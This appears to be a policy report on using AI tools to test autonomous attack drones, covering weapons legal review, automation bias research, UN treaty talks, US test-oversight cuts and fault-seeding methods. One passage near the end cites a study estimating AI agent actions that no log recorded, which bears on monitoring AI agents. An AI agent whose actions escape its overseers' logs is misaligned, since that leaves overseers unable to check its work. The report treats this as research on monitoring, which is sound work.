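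The bill's wording may still cover AI systems used for testing. Its prohibitions apply to any AI the department uses, including for purposes other than weapons, and they forbid uses that pose an unacceptable risk to a person's safety. An official could argue that a scenario generator with gaps poses such a risk, but only after someone has found the gaps.

The bill also makes testing the operators optional. Such a test "may" examine whether they have enough time to think and can reject the weapon's suggestions. There is a good case for making this testing compulsory, and for running the same kind of test on the officials who approve the evidence.

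### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia, China, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, but the United States, India and Israel are not.

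The United States has conducted legal reviews under its own policy since 1974, before the protocol existed. Lawyers in the military departments carry out most of them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, holds that every state needs to review its weapons because it cannot otherwise know that it is obeying the law. Relatively few states are known to have a formal procedure, and they rarely publish the results.

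A reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They also ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects. The reviewer judges the weapon by its normal, expected use, so rifles are not unlawful just because a soldier could aim one at a civilian.

A legal reviewer assessing a rifle can largely leave the choice of target to the soldier. An autonomous drone chooses its own target, so part of what the law requires of a soldier now depends on software. The reviewer has to know how often the drone mistakes a civilian for a fighter, and under what conditions. The reviewer can't learn this by reading the design documents or inspecting the neural network, so the legal conclusion depends heavily on test data.

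The words "some or all circumstances" make the breakdown by condition especially important. A reviewer can approve the drone for open country and forbid its use in towns, or approve it only by day. Suppose the drone did not fail in 3,000 runs, 40 of them at dusk. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.1% overall, but about 7% at dusk. A reviewer who sees only the overall figure cannot tell how little evidence there is for dusk.

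International law sets no maximum error rate, so a person has to decide whether 0.1% or 7% is acceptable for a given mission. One possible standard is the error rate of careful soldiers, but armed forces seldom have good figures on how often soldiers misidentify people. The reviewer would still have to make this judgment after more tests, although better tests would clarify what is being judged.

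### What the reviewer can no longer check

Reviewers have always relied on other people's work, but when engineers plan and score a test, the reviewer can ask them about things the report left out. An engineer may recall, for example, that the team dropped the smoke trials because the smoke machine broke. If AI chose the scenarios and summarised the results, there may be nobody who can supply this information.

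| What the reviewer wants to know | If engineers ran the test | If AI chose the scenarios and wrote the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Why are there no runs in smoke? | The test director can explain, and colleagues can confirm or dispute it | A model can produce a reason, but it may have had nothing to do with the omission |
| Did the test score any failures as passes? | The reviewer can question the scorers and watch recordings | The reviewer can only watch recordings or rescore them |
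| What did the summary leave out? | Engineers who saw the runs can object to it | Possibly nobody saw the runs |
| Was the drone ever close to failing? | Engineers may remember odd behaviour that passed | It depends on whether anyone told the model to report near misses |

A lawyer might receive a test summary that reads "3,000 runs, two anomalies, both corrected". In ten other runs, the drone broke off its attack less than a second before impact, but the AI judge passed them all because no civilian died. A test pilot would probably have mentioned those runs. The summary is accurate under the rule the judge applied, and the lawyer would have no reason to ask about them.

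The reviewer can still check some of the scoring by watching a random 300 of the 3,000 recordings. At five minutes each, this takes 25 hours, which is reasonable for a weapon that can kill people. If the AI judge scored all 300 correctly, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it got at most about 28 of the 3,000 wrong. But checking the scores cannot reveal conditions that the generator left out.

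### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, or to stop looking for things the machine has not flagged. Most experiments on it come from aviation and medicine, and none of those described here studied people who review weapons.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that alerted them to most events. They missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. This resembles the problem of a missing scenario, since the aid's error was an omission, not wrong advice.

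Wrong advice also misleads experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
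| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these scans wrong. Some of the difference may reflect harder scans.

Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received correct advice on every case, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points.

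Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) is the study closest to military use. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. If this carries over to officials, a short introductory course could make them worse reviewers. But the participants were members of the public with no responsibility for the outcome.

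Weapons reviewers have some advantages over these participants. They have weeks instead of minutes, they can ask for more data, and an error could end their careers. But officials who receive only a summary are at a serious disadvantage. The radiologists could have overruled the suggestion by looking harder at the scan, while these officials have no underlying evidence to examine, so their care and experience are less useful.

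### Could AI do the legal review?

A language model could also do part of the lawyer's work. It could search treaties and earlier reviews, compare the test results with the legal questions, and draft the opinion. It could also sort software updates by whether they need a fresh review. Using a model for this sorting is tempting because, if a drone's software changes every week, a lawyer would otherwise have to read 52 sets of changes a year.

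Some uses of AI in legal reviews are defensible. Many states have no formal review procedure and few specialists, and a small legal office could improve its reviews by using a model to find questions it has missed, such as those about night-time use. A lawyer can check the model's draft against the treaty, as they would a junior colleague's.

The legal review could repeat a mistake in the test evidence instead of catching it. For example, the requirements document fails to count the armed shepherd as a civilian, so a legal model relying on that document and the AI judge's verdicts would find no unlawful attack in the record. A lawyer who knows the region might ask about armed shepherds, because the law protects civilians who take no part in the fighting, even if they own rifles.

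Checking one model's opinion with another model may not help much, since the models in the Colombian law experiment usually made the same mistakes. Using a model to sort updates also carries a risk, because no lawyer reads the changes it classes as minor.

Article 36 places the duty on the state without specifying who must do the work, so it doesn't clearly forbid an AI-written opinion. But a state that could not explain how it reached its conclusion would have trouble showing that it had made a determination.

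### What the treaty talks produced on testing

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties, restricts particular weapons. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from December, contains the most detailed language on testing. Under it, states should make sure people understand a weapon's capabilities and limits through testing, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". They should also conduct legal reviews, review changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets, and reduce automation bias as far as possible.

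The December draft does not address who, or what, designs the simulations. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, objected to the reliance on simulation itself, arguing that realistic simulations can indicate how weapons will behave only when the weapons are simpler and deterministic. That claim is too strong, since AI pilots trained in simulation have flown a real F-16 much as expected. But the objection is sound for conditions the simulator leaves out, and a complex learned system is more likely than a simpler one to fail in a way nobody thought to simulate.

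The wording became weaker in September 2026, in the last days before the group adopted its report. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the chair telling delegates on 3 September that understanding is "difficult to ensure". He had therefore changed one paragraph so that states would ensure only that the matter "can be understood". A 2,000-page machine-prepared test report that an expert could follow in principle might meet the new wording, even if nobody had read it.

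Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to keep provisions requiring the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On 3 September, the day before the group adopted its final report, Armenia's delegate was still welcoming the draft's safeguards on reliability. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays an anonymously sourced account that US and Russian diplomats deleted the phrase "predictable and reliable" in the final 15 hours. At a later meeting, Austria publicly complained about last-minute changes by "a few delegations", which it did not name (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). Its complaint fits the anonymous account.

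Removing the word "reliable" affects testing more than most of the other changes do. A duty to field only reliable weapons would have given reviewers a reason to ask how reliable a weapon is, in which conditions, and on what evidence.

The report's definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", could also widen legal review. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that a sensor or data-processing program might count as part of a weapon simply because it can feed into targeting, and might then need an Article 36 review. A scenario generator would probably remain outside even this broad definition, because it is used only before the weapon reaches the field. An AI model that helped test the drone and later helped it identify targets would be harder to exclude.

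In November, the CCW's Seventh Review Conference failed to start negotiations on a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how Russia opposed the word "negotiate" until delegates replaced it with "elaborate". A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was also removed. Løvold favours a treaty, but the changes he describes match the outcome.

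### Can good testing satisfy the law?

The United States favoured voluntary norms at the conference. In 2023 it had launched a political declaration on military AI that calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Russia also argued that existing law is sufficient. It told the conference's preparatory committee in September that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control.

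The legal scholars Anderson, Reisner and Waxman defended a similar view of the law in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014). They argued that existing rules can govern these weapons if states review and test them carefully, and that whether a weapon is lawful depends largely on where it operates. A system that attacks submarines in the open ocean will meet few civilians, so it might be lawful there even with modest recognition software. On this view, a general ban would forbid some weapons that could be used lawfully, and perhaps some that would harm fewer civilians than soldiers do.

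States that want a treaty reply that the laws of war were not written with machines that choose targets in mind. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. JURIST reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are designed or used to attack people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to restrict the rest.

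Human control over each attack can make up for some gaps in testing. An operator who sees smoke over a village can call a drone back, even if no test ever included smoke. This is a strong practical argument for the treaty states, even if testing is very good. But the operator needs a working video link and enough time to decide, and an enemy can jam the link.

A ban on unpredictable weapons would depend on test evidence as much as the American approach does. The *Rolling text* would prohibit using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects, and a state would apply that rule by looking at how the weapon had behaved in tests. Under either set of rules, an honest official could certify a drone that fails in smoke if the tests left out smoke.

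## Who independently checks the tests?

If a programme's tests leave out a condition such as smoke, someone outside the programme may still notice. For the largest US weapons programmes, that is part of the job of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose Pentagon office is independent of the developers. Since 2025 the office has had far fewer staff, while the Pentagon has pushed to field AI faster.

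Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in combat and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed, as POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* recounts. The armed services have their own agencies that plan and carry out operational tests. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), DOT&E approves those plans for major programmes and assesses whether the tests were adequate. For the attack drone, the Army's testers might plan flights over a mock village, and DOT&E could object that the plan includes no smoke.

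The law requires this approval only for expensive programmes. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) gives the thresholds as $525 million for research and development or $3 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. If the drone cost $50,000, the Army could buy nearly 60,000 before reaching the procurement threshold. DOT&E can add smaller programmes to its oversight list, but it needs staff to oversee them.

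### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to reduce its staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 20 were vacant, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support, much of which came from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that also manages the department's raw test data.

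GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published in June, examines the effects. It breaks down the authorised civilian posts by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
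| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May figures add up to 89 rather than 126, so the breakdown apparently leaves out some posts. The breakdown also shows that the office had regained 15 posts by January 2026, ten of them in space and cyber and only one in land warfare.

The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense reports that some programmes left because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because officials decided they no longer needed oversight. POGO, a watchdog group, says the cuts ended DOT&E's oversight of operational testing for the Army's new rifle. Before the cuts, the office had about two programmes per authorised civilian post. With 173 programmes, it had almost six per post in June 2025 and about four in January 2026. These ratios are rough because the posts include administrative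 staff.

DOT&E's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They said this made weapons more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". According to Breaking Defense, the office lost expertise in electronic warfare, among other fields. This matters for autonomous drones because an enemy will try to jam them. The officers also had fewer secure rooms for classified work, and the break in IDA's contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

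GAO relied partly on interviews with people who had fewer colleagues and more work after the reorganisation. Their accounts are good evidence of the workload but cannot show how many faults will go unnoticed. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

Coverage is thinnest for the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route that lets programmes bypass many of the usual steps. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that DOT&E's list included 15 of roughly 110 active fast-track programmes in February 2026. DOT&E is not checking the tests of the other 95 or so, though those tests may still be good. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more fast-track programmes. The action officers worry that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire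 tests.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in DOT&E that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The services already test their own weapons, so a second office reviewing the same plans can look like duplication.

Delay also creates risks. GAO found in its 2025 report that 79 major programmes were expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first capability. Even a carefully tested drone may face jammers its designers had never heard of if it arrives two years late.

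But GAO does not regard testing as the main cause of the delays. It says testing is often the "canary in the coal mine", because tests reveal problems that began with unrealistic plans. If so, a shorter test would save time mainly by leaving those problems in the weapon. The official explanation for the cuts may also be incomplete. Albon cites anonymous sources who said senior leaders were frustrated by DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, a $175 billion missile-defence project.

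The Department of War (2026) argued more broadly for speed in its January 2026 AI strategy, a memorandum from Hegseth, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum lists test and evaluation among possible "blockers", along with contracting and data-sharing rules, and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. Hegseth also called such barriers "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

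The strategy still calls for testing through continuous field experiments, with user feedback within days, and through faster AI-enabled simulation in a project named Ender's Foundry. Field use can reveal faults that simulators miss, as jamming in Ukraine did. However, users notice some faults more easily than others. Soldiers will report a drone that fails to launch, but they may never learn that a drone killed a shepherd behind enemy lines. Rapid feedback is therefore a weaker substitute for testing when the weapon chooses its own targets.

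The board's power to waive rules does not extend to DOT&E's legal duty to approve test plans for major programmes. But the board could presumably waive the rule that testers must keep a dataset separate from the developers', because that rule comes from a department manual.

The strategy also sets a target of deploying new commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. An AI judge updated on that schedule would need a new check after each release, and programme staff could be tempted to skip it to save time.

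### Who will test the new command's drones?

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Congress still has to authorise it. A team called Project Agincourt is setting it up and reports directly to Hegseth.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the team's one-page memo of 30 November. The team is to discuss new acquisition powers with Congress by 31 December, nominate a commander by 7 January and have the command partly operational by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the legislation, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. The approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities".

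None of the milestones Vincent reports concerns testing. A one-page memo leaves out a great deal, so it is too early to conclude that the command will test its weapons poorly. But if the command can buy its own drones, someone has to decide whether the services' test agencies or an agency of its own will examine them. An agency under the same commander would probably work faster, but it would answer to the person with the most to gain from early delivery. Cheap drones bought in small batches might also fall below the cost thresholds that trigger DOT&E oversight.

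### The missing public reports

The public used to be able to read about faults in major weapons in DOT&E's annual reports. By 31 July 2026, all the unclassified annual reports had disappeared from DOT&E's website, according to a letter to Hegseth (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, Democrats on the two armed services committees, sent the letter on 12 August. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) also reports the removal.

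The lawmakers asked Hegseth to restore the reports, reverse the staff cuts and answer 26 questions by 26 August. They argued that Congress had always intended the public to have unclassified reports. The law they quoted requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version whenever the main report is classified or restricted. That passage does not mention a website, so taking the old reports down may defeat the law's purpose without breaking this rule.

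Congress had already responded to the staff cuts when two of its members, Warren and Norcross, wrote their letter. Its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties. Warren and Norcross say that the department is not meeting this requirement and has offered no analysis to justify the cuts.

Without the reports, outsiders will find it harder to learn whether an autonomous weapon passed in live flights or mostly in simulation. They will depend more on manufacturers' statements and press accounts, which have given an incomplete picture of recent drone failures.

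### What a survey of ten AI projects found

In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* looked at how the Pentagon applies its responsible AI principles. GAO asked ten parts of the department, such as the Army and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition, but not all were weapons. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February, and officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

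NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten respondents said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use, which could be a good sign, because a team that has found none may not have looked hard enough.

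GAO warns that ten projects cannot represent the whole department. Even if the sample were random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Some projects were at an early stage when the respondents answered in the summer of 2025.

The findings about the department's own staff do not depend on this small sample. The department's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and the division in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The department agreed to GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing problem, but had carried out neither by 22 October, according to NPR. The division does not approve weapons tests, but its tasks include helping to assess and test AI. A DOT&E officer looking for help with an AI judge would therefore find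 few specialists there.

### What can a government tester inspect?

A supplier may own the scenario generator, the simulator and the data from the runs. This could happen with a product like Booz Allen's ATEM, which drafts test plans. The tester can check some of the supplier's work from the output alone, but other checks need access to the tools.

| What the supplier owns | What a tester can check from the output | What the tester needs access for |
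|---|---|---|
| Scenario generator | Whether the delivered scenarios include smoke | Whether the supplier discarded any scenarios, and which model wrote them |
| Simulator | Whether its predictions match live flights | Why they differ, and which conditions it cannot represent |
| AI judge | Whether it scored a sample of recordings correctly | Which rubric and training labels led to its mistakes |
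| Test data | Whether the delivered recordings support the summary | Whether any runs are missing |

Suppose the supplier runs 3,200 simulated attacks, discards 200 of them as "simulator errors" and delivers the other 3,000, all without a failure. The tester would calculate an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. If 40 of the discarded runs were real failures, the drone failed in more than 1% of the valid runs. This could happen without any intent to deceive, since an engineer could easily mistake an odd failure for a simulator fault. But the tester needs the complete logs to discover the mistake.

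Testers already have trouble getting models and data from contractors. Air Force officials told GAO that this had in some cases taken an extra year of negotiation. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* reports that testers of the T-7A training jet struggled to get data in time and that cybersecurity rules made it hard to transfer large files. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force respondent to the AI survey complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. These examples are not about AI test tools, but a supplier could withhold such a tool for the same commercial reasons.

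The contract largely determines what testers may see, and testers often have little say in it. Officials from nearly half of the eight weapons programmes GAO examined in its 2025 report said they had not asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy. The department's test policies do not say whether testers should have access to a contractor's digital twin, a virtual copy of the weapon. The Army's test policy dates from 2018, before the current system for buying weapons existed.

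GAO made 13 recommendations to update such policies. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. It had carried out none of them, according to the August letter from Warren and Norcross. In November 2025, Hegseth ordered the department to modernise its test facilities and reduce test oversight. GAO had already finished its draft and did not assess the order's effects.

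For most of these checks, the government would need only the right to run the tool, read its settings and keep the complete logs. Buying full rights to every tool would be expensive, and some companies might refuse to sell them. The January strategy could help because it directs programmes that buy AI to insist on open interfaces that outside companies can use without the main contractor's help. A tester could then connect a different simulator or judge to the drone's software, but the interface would not give them access to the training labels or the discarded runs.

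The government can also have trouble getting its own data when a contractor manages them, as it did for two months after IDA's contract stopped. GAO therefore asked whether the department needs its own repository for digital test data.

### Could AI replace the lost staff?

A language model could help a small office examine more by comparing all 173 programmes' test plans with accident reports and intelligence on enemy jammers, then listing the conditions each plan leaves out. An officer could easily verify an omission by opening the plan. Warren and Norcross seem to expect some automation, because they asked how DOT&E would measure its performance in duties that AI might supplement.

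Some of this work was probably too much even for the old office. Checking a random sample of 300 recordings takes about 25 hours. If the software changed every week, an officer with four drone programmes would need about 100 hours a week to do this for every update, and an officer with two would need about 50. No realistic increase in staff would let people review every update this way.

If the tool finds nothing wrong with a plan that leaves out a new type of jammer, an electronic-warfare specialist might still notice the omission, but an officer from another field would have little reason to doubt the tool. DOT&E has lost some of the people who could have noticed. The officers who remain may also be prone to automation bias, like the students in the flight-monitoring experiment.

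Suppose specialists notice 60% of the gaps in the plans they read but have time to read only a third of the plans, so they find 20% of all gaps. A tool that reads every plan and finds 80% of the gaps is much better by this measure. But if the tool doesn't check whether plans include tests in smoke, it may approve all 173 plans without them.

The workload is a strong argument for using AI tools, but it does not justify losing the specialists. A few experts in each field could review the plans the tool has approved, where its omissions would otherwise go unnoticed. Such people may be hard to hire. Some officials at the Pentagon and other federal agencies had difficulty finding AI experts even to evaluate contractors' proposals, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). In June 2026, DOT&E was analysing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.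 If it counts only the hours that AI could save, it will underestimate how many specialists it needs.

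## What can reduce the risk of shared blind spots?

A test office that relies on AI tools needs to know how many failures the tools miss. The most direct way to find out is fault seeding, in which people plant faults in the weapon's software and count how many the tools find.

Suppose a separate team makes 50 copies of the attack drone's software and puts one fault in each. In one copy, the drone ignores people who are lying down. In another, it loses track of bystanders when smoke cuts visibility below 50 metres. The tester, a scenario generator with an AI judge, finds 40 of the 50. It also finds 20 natural faults, which nobody planted, in the original software. If it finds natural faults as often as planted ones, those 20 are 80% of the total:

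20 / (40/50) = 25.

About five natural faults would then remain undetected. Fifty planted faults are a small sample, so the tester's detection rate could be between about 66% and 90%, which implies a total of 22 to 30 natural faults.

Planting faults checks the generator as well as the judge. If the generator never produces smoke, it will not trigger a fault that appears only in smoke, and the missed fault reveals the missing condition. Evaluators can also plant faults in several conditions and compare the detection rates to see whether the AI tester is weakest where the drone is weakest, which is the relationship the covariance formula measures.

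### Why planted faults flatter the tester

Planted faults are usually easier to find than natural ones, which makes the estimate of missed faults too low. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 language models check code for computer chips. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 natural faults (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) found the same tendency in ordinary software, using eight automatic bug-finding tools on 16 programs. In *VeriLoop* (2026), every AI auditor caught all five artificial faults, but one auditor missed one of the two natural faults in all six attempts. Two natural faults are very little evidence, though the repeated miss suggests that running the same auditor again would not have helped.

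If the drone's tester also missed natural faults three times as often as planted ones, it would miss 60% of the natural faults instead of 20%. The 20 it found would then be 40% of a total of 50, leaving 30 undetected instead of five.

Reusing past faults that occurred naturally makes the exercise more realistic. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how Briand and colleagues put 15 to 29 past defects back into each of four requirements documents before professionals inspected them. A drone maker could do the same with faults it has already fixed. AI can also write faults that are harder to catch. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) found, on short programming exercises, that showing a model the existing tests made it up to seven times as likely to produce a real fault that those tests miss.

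The model that writes the tests should not also write the faults planted to check them. If it fails to account for smoke, it will neither plant a fault that appears in smoke nor test for one, and its score will look excellent despite this gap.

Testers should also plant the faults one at a time. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), one model found 94% of security flaws in files with a single flaw and 46% in files with nine. *MultiVulnBench* (Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues) describes the same drop and provides 20,000 files for measuring it.

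The usual score for tests of this kind can also mislead, because it counts only tests that pass on the original software and fail on the altered copy. A test that finds a fault already in the original software fails there, so the score leaves it out. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* therefore treats the score as meaningful only when the original software is presumed correct, an assumption that testers should not make about a weapon they are evaluating.

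Fault seeding is becoming faster. *FaultGene* (2026), a paper on testing self-driving software, estimates that engineers need 12 hours to prepare one type of fault by hand and ten minutes with a fine-tuned language model. For 50 types, that is 600 hours by hand and about eight with the model, plus the time for the test runs.

### Estimating the total from two testers

Two testers who examine the same software separately can also produce an estimate, without any planted faults. Say tester A finds 30 faults, tester B finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists, so they have found 36 different faults. B found 18 of A's 30, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all faults, its 24 are 60% of the total:

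N = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

Four faults would then remain. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking one catch and checking how many marked animals turn up in the next. Chapman's correction for small samples gives (31 × 25) / 19 − 1 = 39.8 faults in total, and the 95% range reaches about 45.

The calculation assumes that B is equally likely to find a fault whether or not A found it. If there are 20 more faults that appear only in smoke, which neither tester generates, A still finds 30, B still finds 24, and 18 are still common to both. The estimate stays at 40, although the true number is 60. Positive correlation between the testers' findings makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, while negative correlation makes the estimate too high, which is a safer mistake with a weapon.

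Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows how badly correlation can hurt. The experiment used overlapping logs to estimate how many actions of AI software agents no log had recorded. Two of the logs passed through relays that the experiment shut down together, so both tended to lose the same actions. With those two logs alone, the 95% interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 runs. With a record of what the agents had actually changed, it did so in 269. (The count leaves out 23 runs with integrity problems.)

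In a separate simulation, Theodoro raised the loss rate by a fifth for actions that this third record could not capture. The share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals were barely wider than before, so a user would have had no warning.

Someone also has to decide whether two reports describe the same fault. Two testers may both report "hit a bystander" when smoke caused one failure and a late turn caused the other. Treating these as one fault inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate. Theodoro found that matching records by their effects instead of by exact identifiers could cut the success rate to 40%.

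Two testers are also fewer than the minimum of four inspectors that *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), a case study in software engineering, gives for a suitable estimate. For a weapon, it seems best to use the estimate only as a reason to keep testing, when it is far above the number of faults found. An estimate close to that number is weak evidence that few faults remain.

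### What makes a second tester different?

Running one model several times does almost nothing to correct its errors. When Mahmud took the majority of five answers from the same model, accuracy did not improve, because the five answers were identical for 93% to 94% of the designs. A vote among models from three providers only matched the best single model, at 97.4%. The best trio, chosen after the results were known, reached 98.2%.

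Buying AI testers from different suppliers does little to guarantee that their blind spots differ. Two companies could sell the Air Force testers built on the same base model, and the National Academies' *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023) warns that a base model is likely to pass its failure modes on to every application adapted from it. This is consistent with the large overlap that researchers have measured between developers' models.

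Using a different method probably helps more. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared AI agents with a rule-based scanner for security flaws, using the scanner's findings as the reference list. One agent found every listed flaw in some categories, but only 8% of the missing resource limits. Snyk sells the scanner, and the comparison cannot show what the scanner missed. The railway experiment provides fairer evidence. In it, an inspector paired with a tester missed fewer faults than two people using the same method.

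For the drone, a language model would pair well with a search tool that scores the distance between the impact and the nearest person, or with a team of engineers who read the design. Buyers should ask which base model, training data, simulator and requirements document each tester uses. Keeping the drone's code from the test writer also helps, since Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests caught more faults when they were generated without access to the faulty code.

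Testing with different simulators can also help. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, used two simulators to test software that steers a small model car. Together, the simulators predicted the software's failures in a more detailed simulation better than either did alone. The method reported a failure only when both simulators agreed. This suits prediction, but testers looking for blind spots should also review failures that only one simulator reports.

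Having people review every run that either judge flags means more false alarms. Mahmud's models rejected correct designs 5.5 times as often as they accepted faulty ones. If two judges each wrongly flag 10% of 3,000 sound runs, independently of each other, people have to review 570 recordings instead of 300. At five minutes per recording, the second judge adds about 22 hours of work, which is not much for testing a weapon.

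### Scenarios the generator has never seen

The US rule on independent datasets hides test data from developers, but it allows AI to write that data. A stricter version would set aside some scenarios that people wrote or took from field incidents, and hide them from both the developers and the AI that generates the tests.

People who have been at the front can report conditions that no generator proposed, such as smoke drifting in from a neighbouring strike, but they don't necessarily write better tests. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), existing human-written tests caught 5 of 29 natural faults in Python programs, and AI-written tests caught 20. The comparison was uneven because the AI had a description of each fault and its correction, but the result suggests that people could supply scenarios and leave much of the test writing to AI. After a reserved scenario has been used, AI can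 turn it into a repeatable test. People should still check the test's expected result, as *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* recommends for AI-written tests in general.

*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) describes a tool that automatically turns failure reports into test scenarios for self-driving cars. The tool could not fully reproduce how the vehicle had moved. Its developers also found no agreed definition of coverage, so nobody can yet say when a collection of scenarios is diverse enough.

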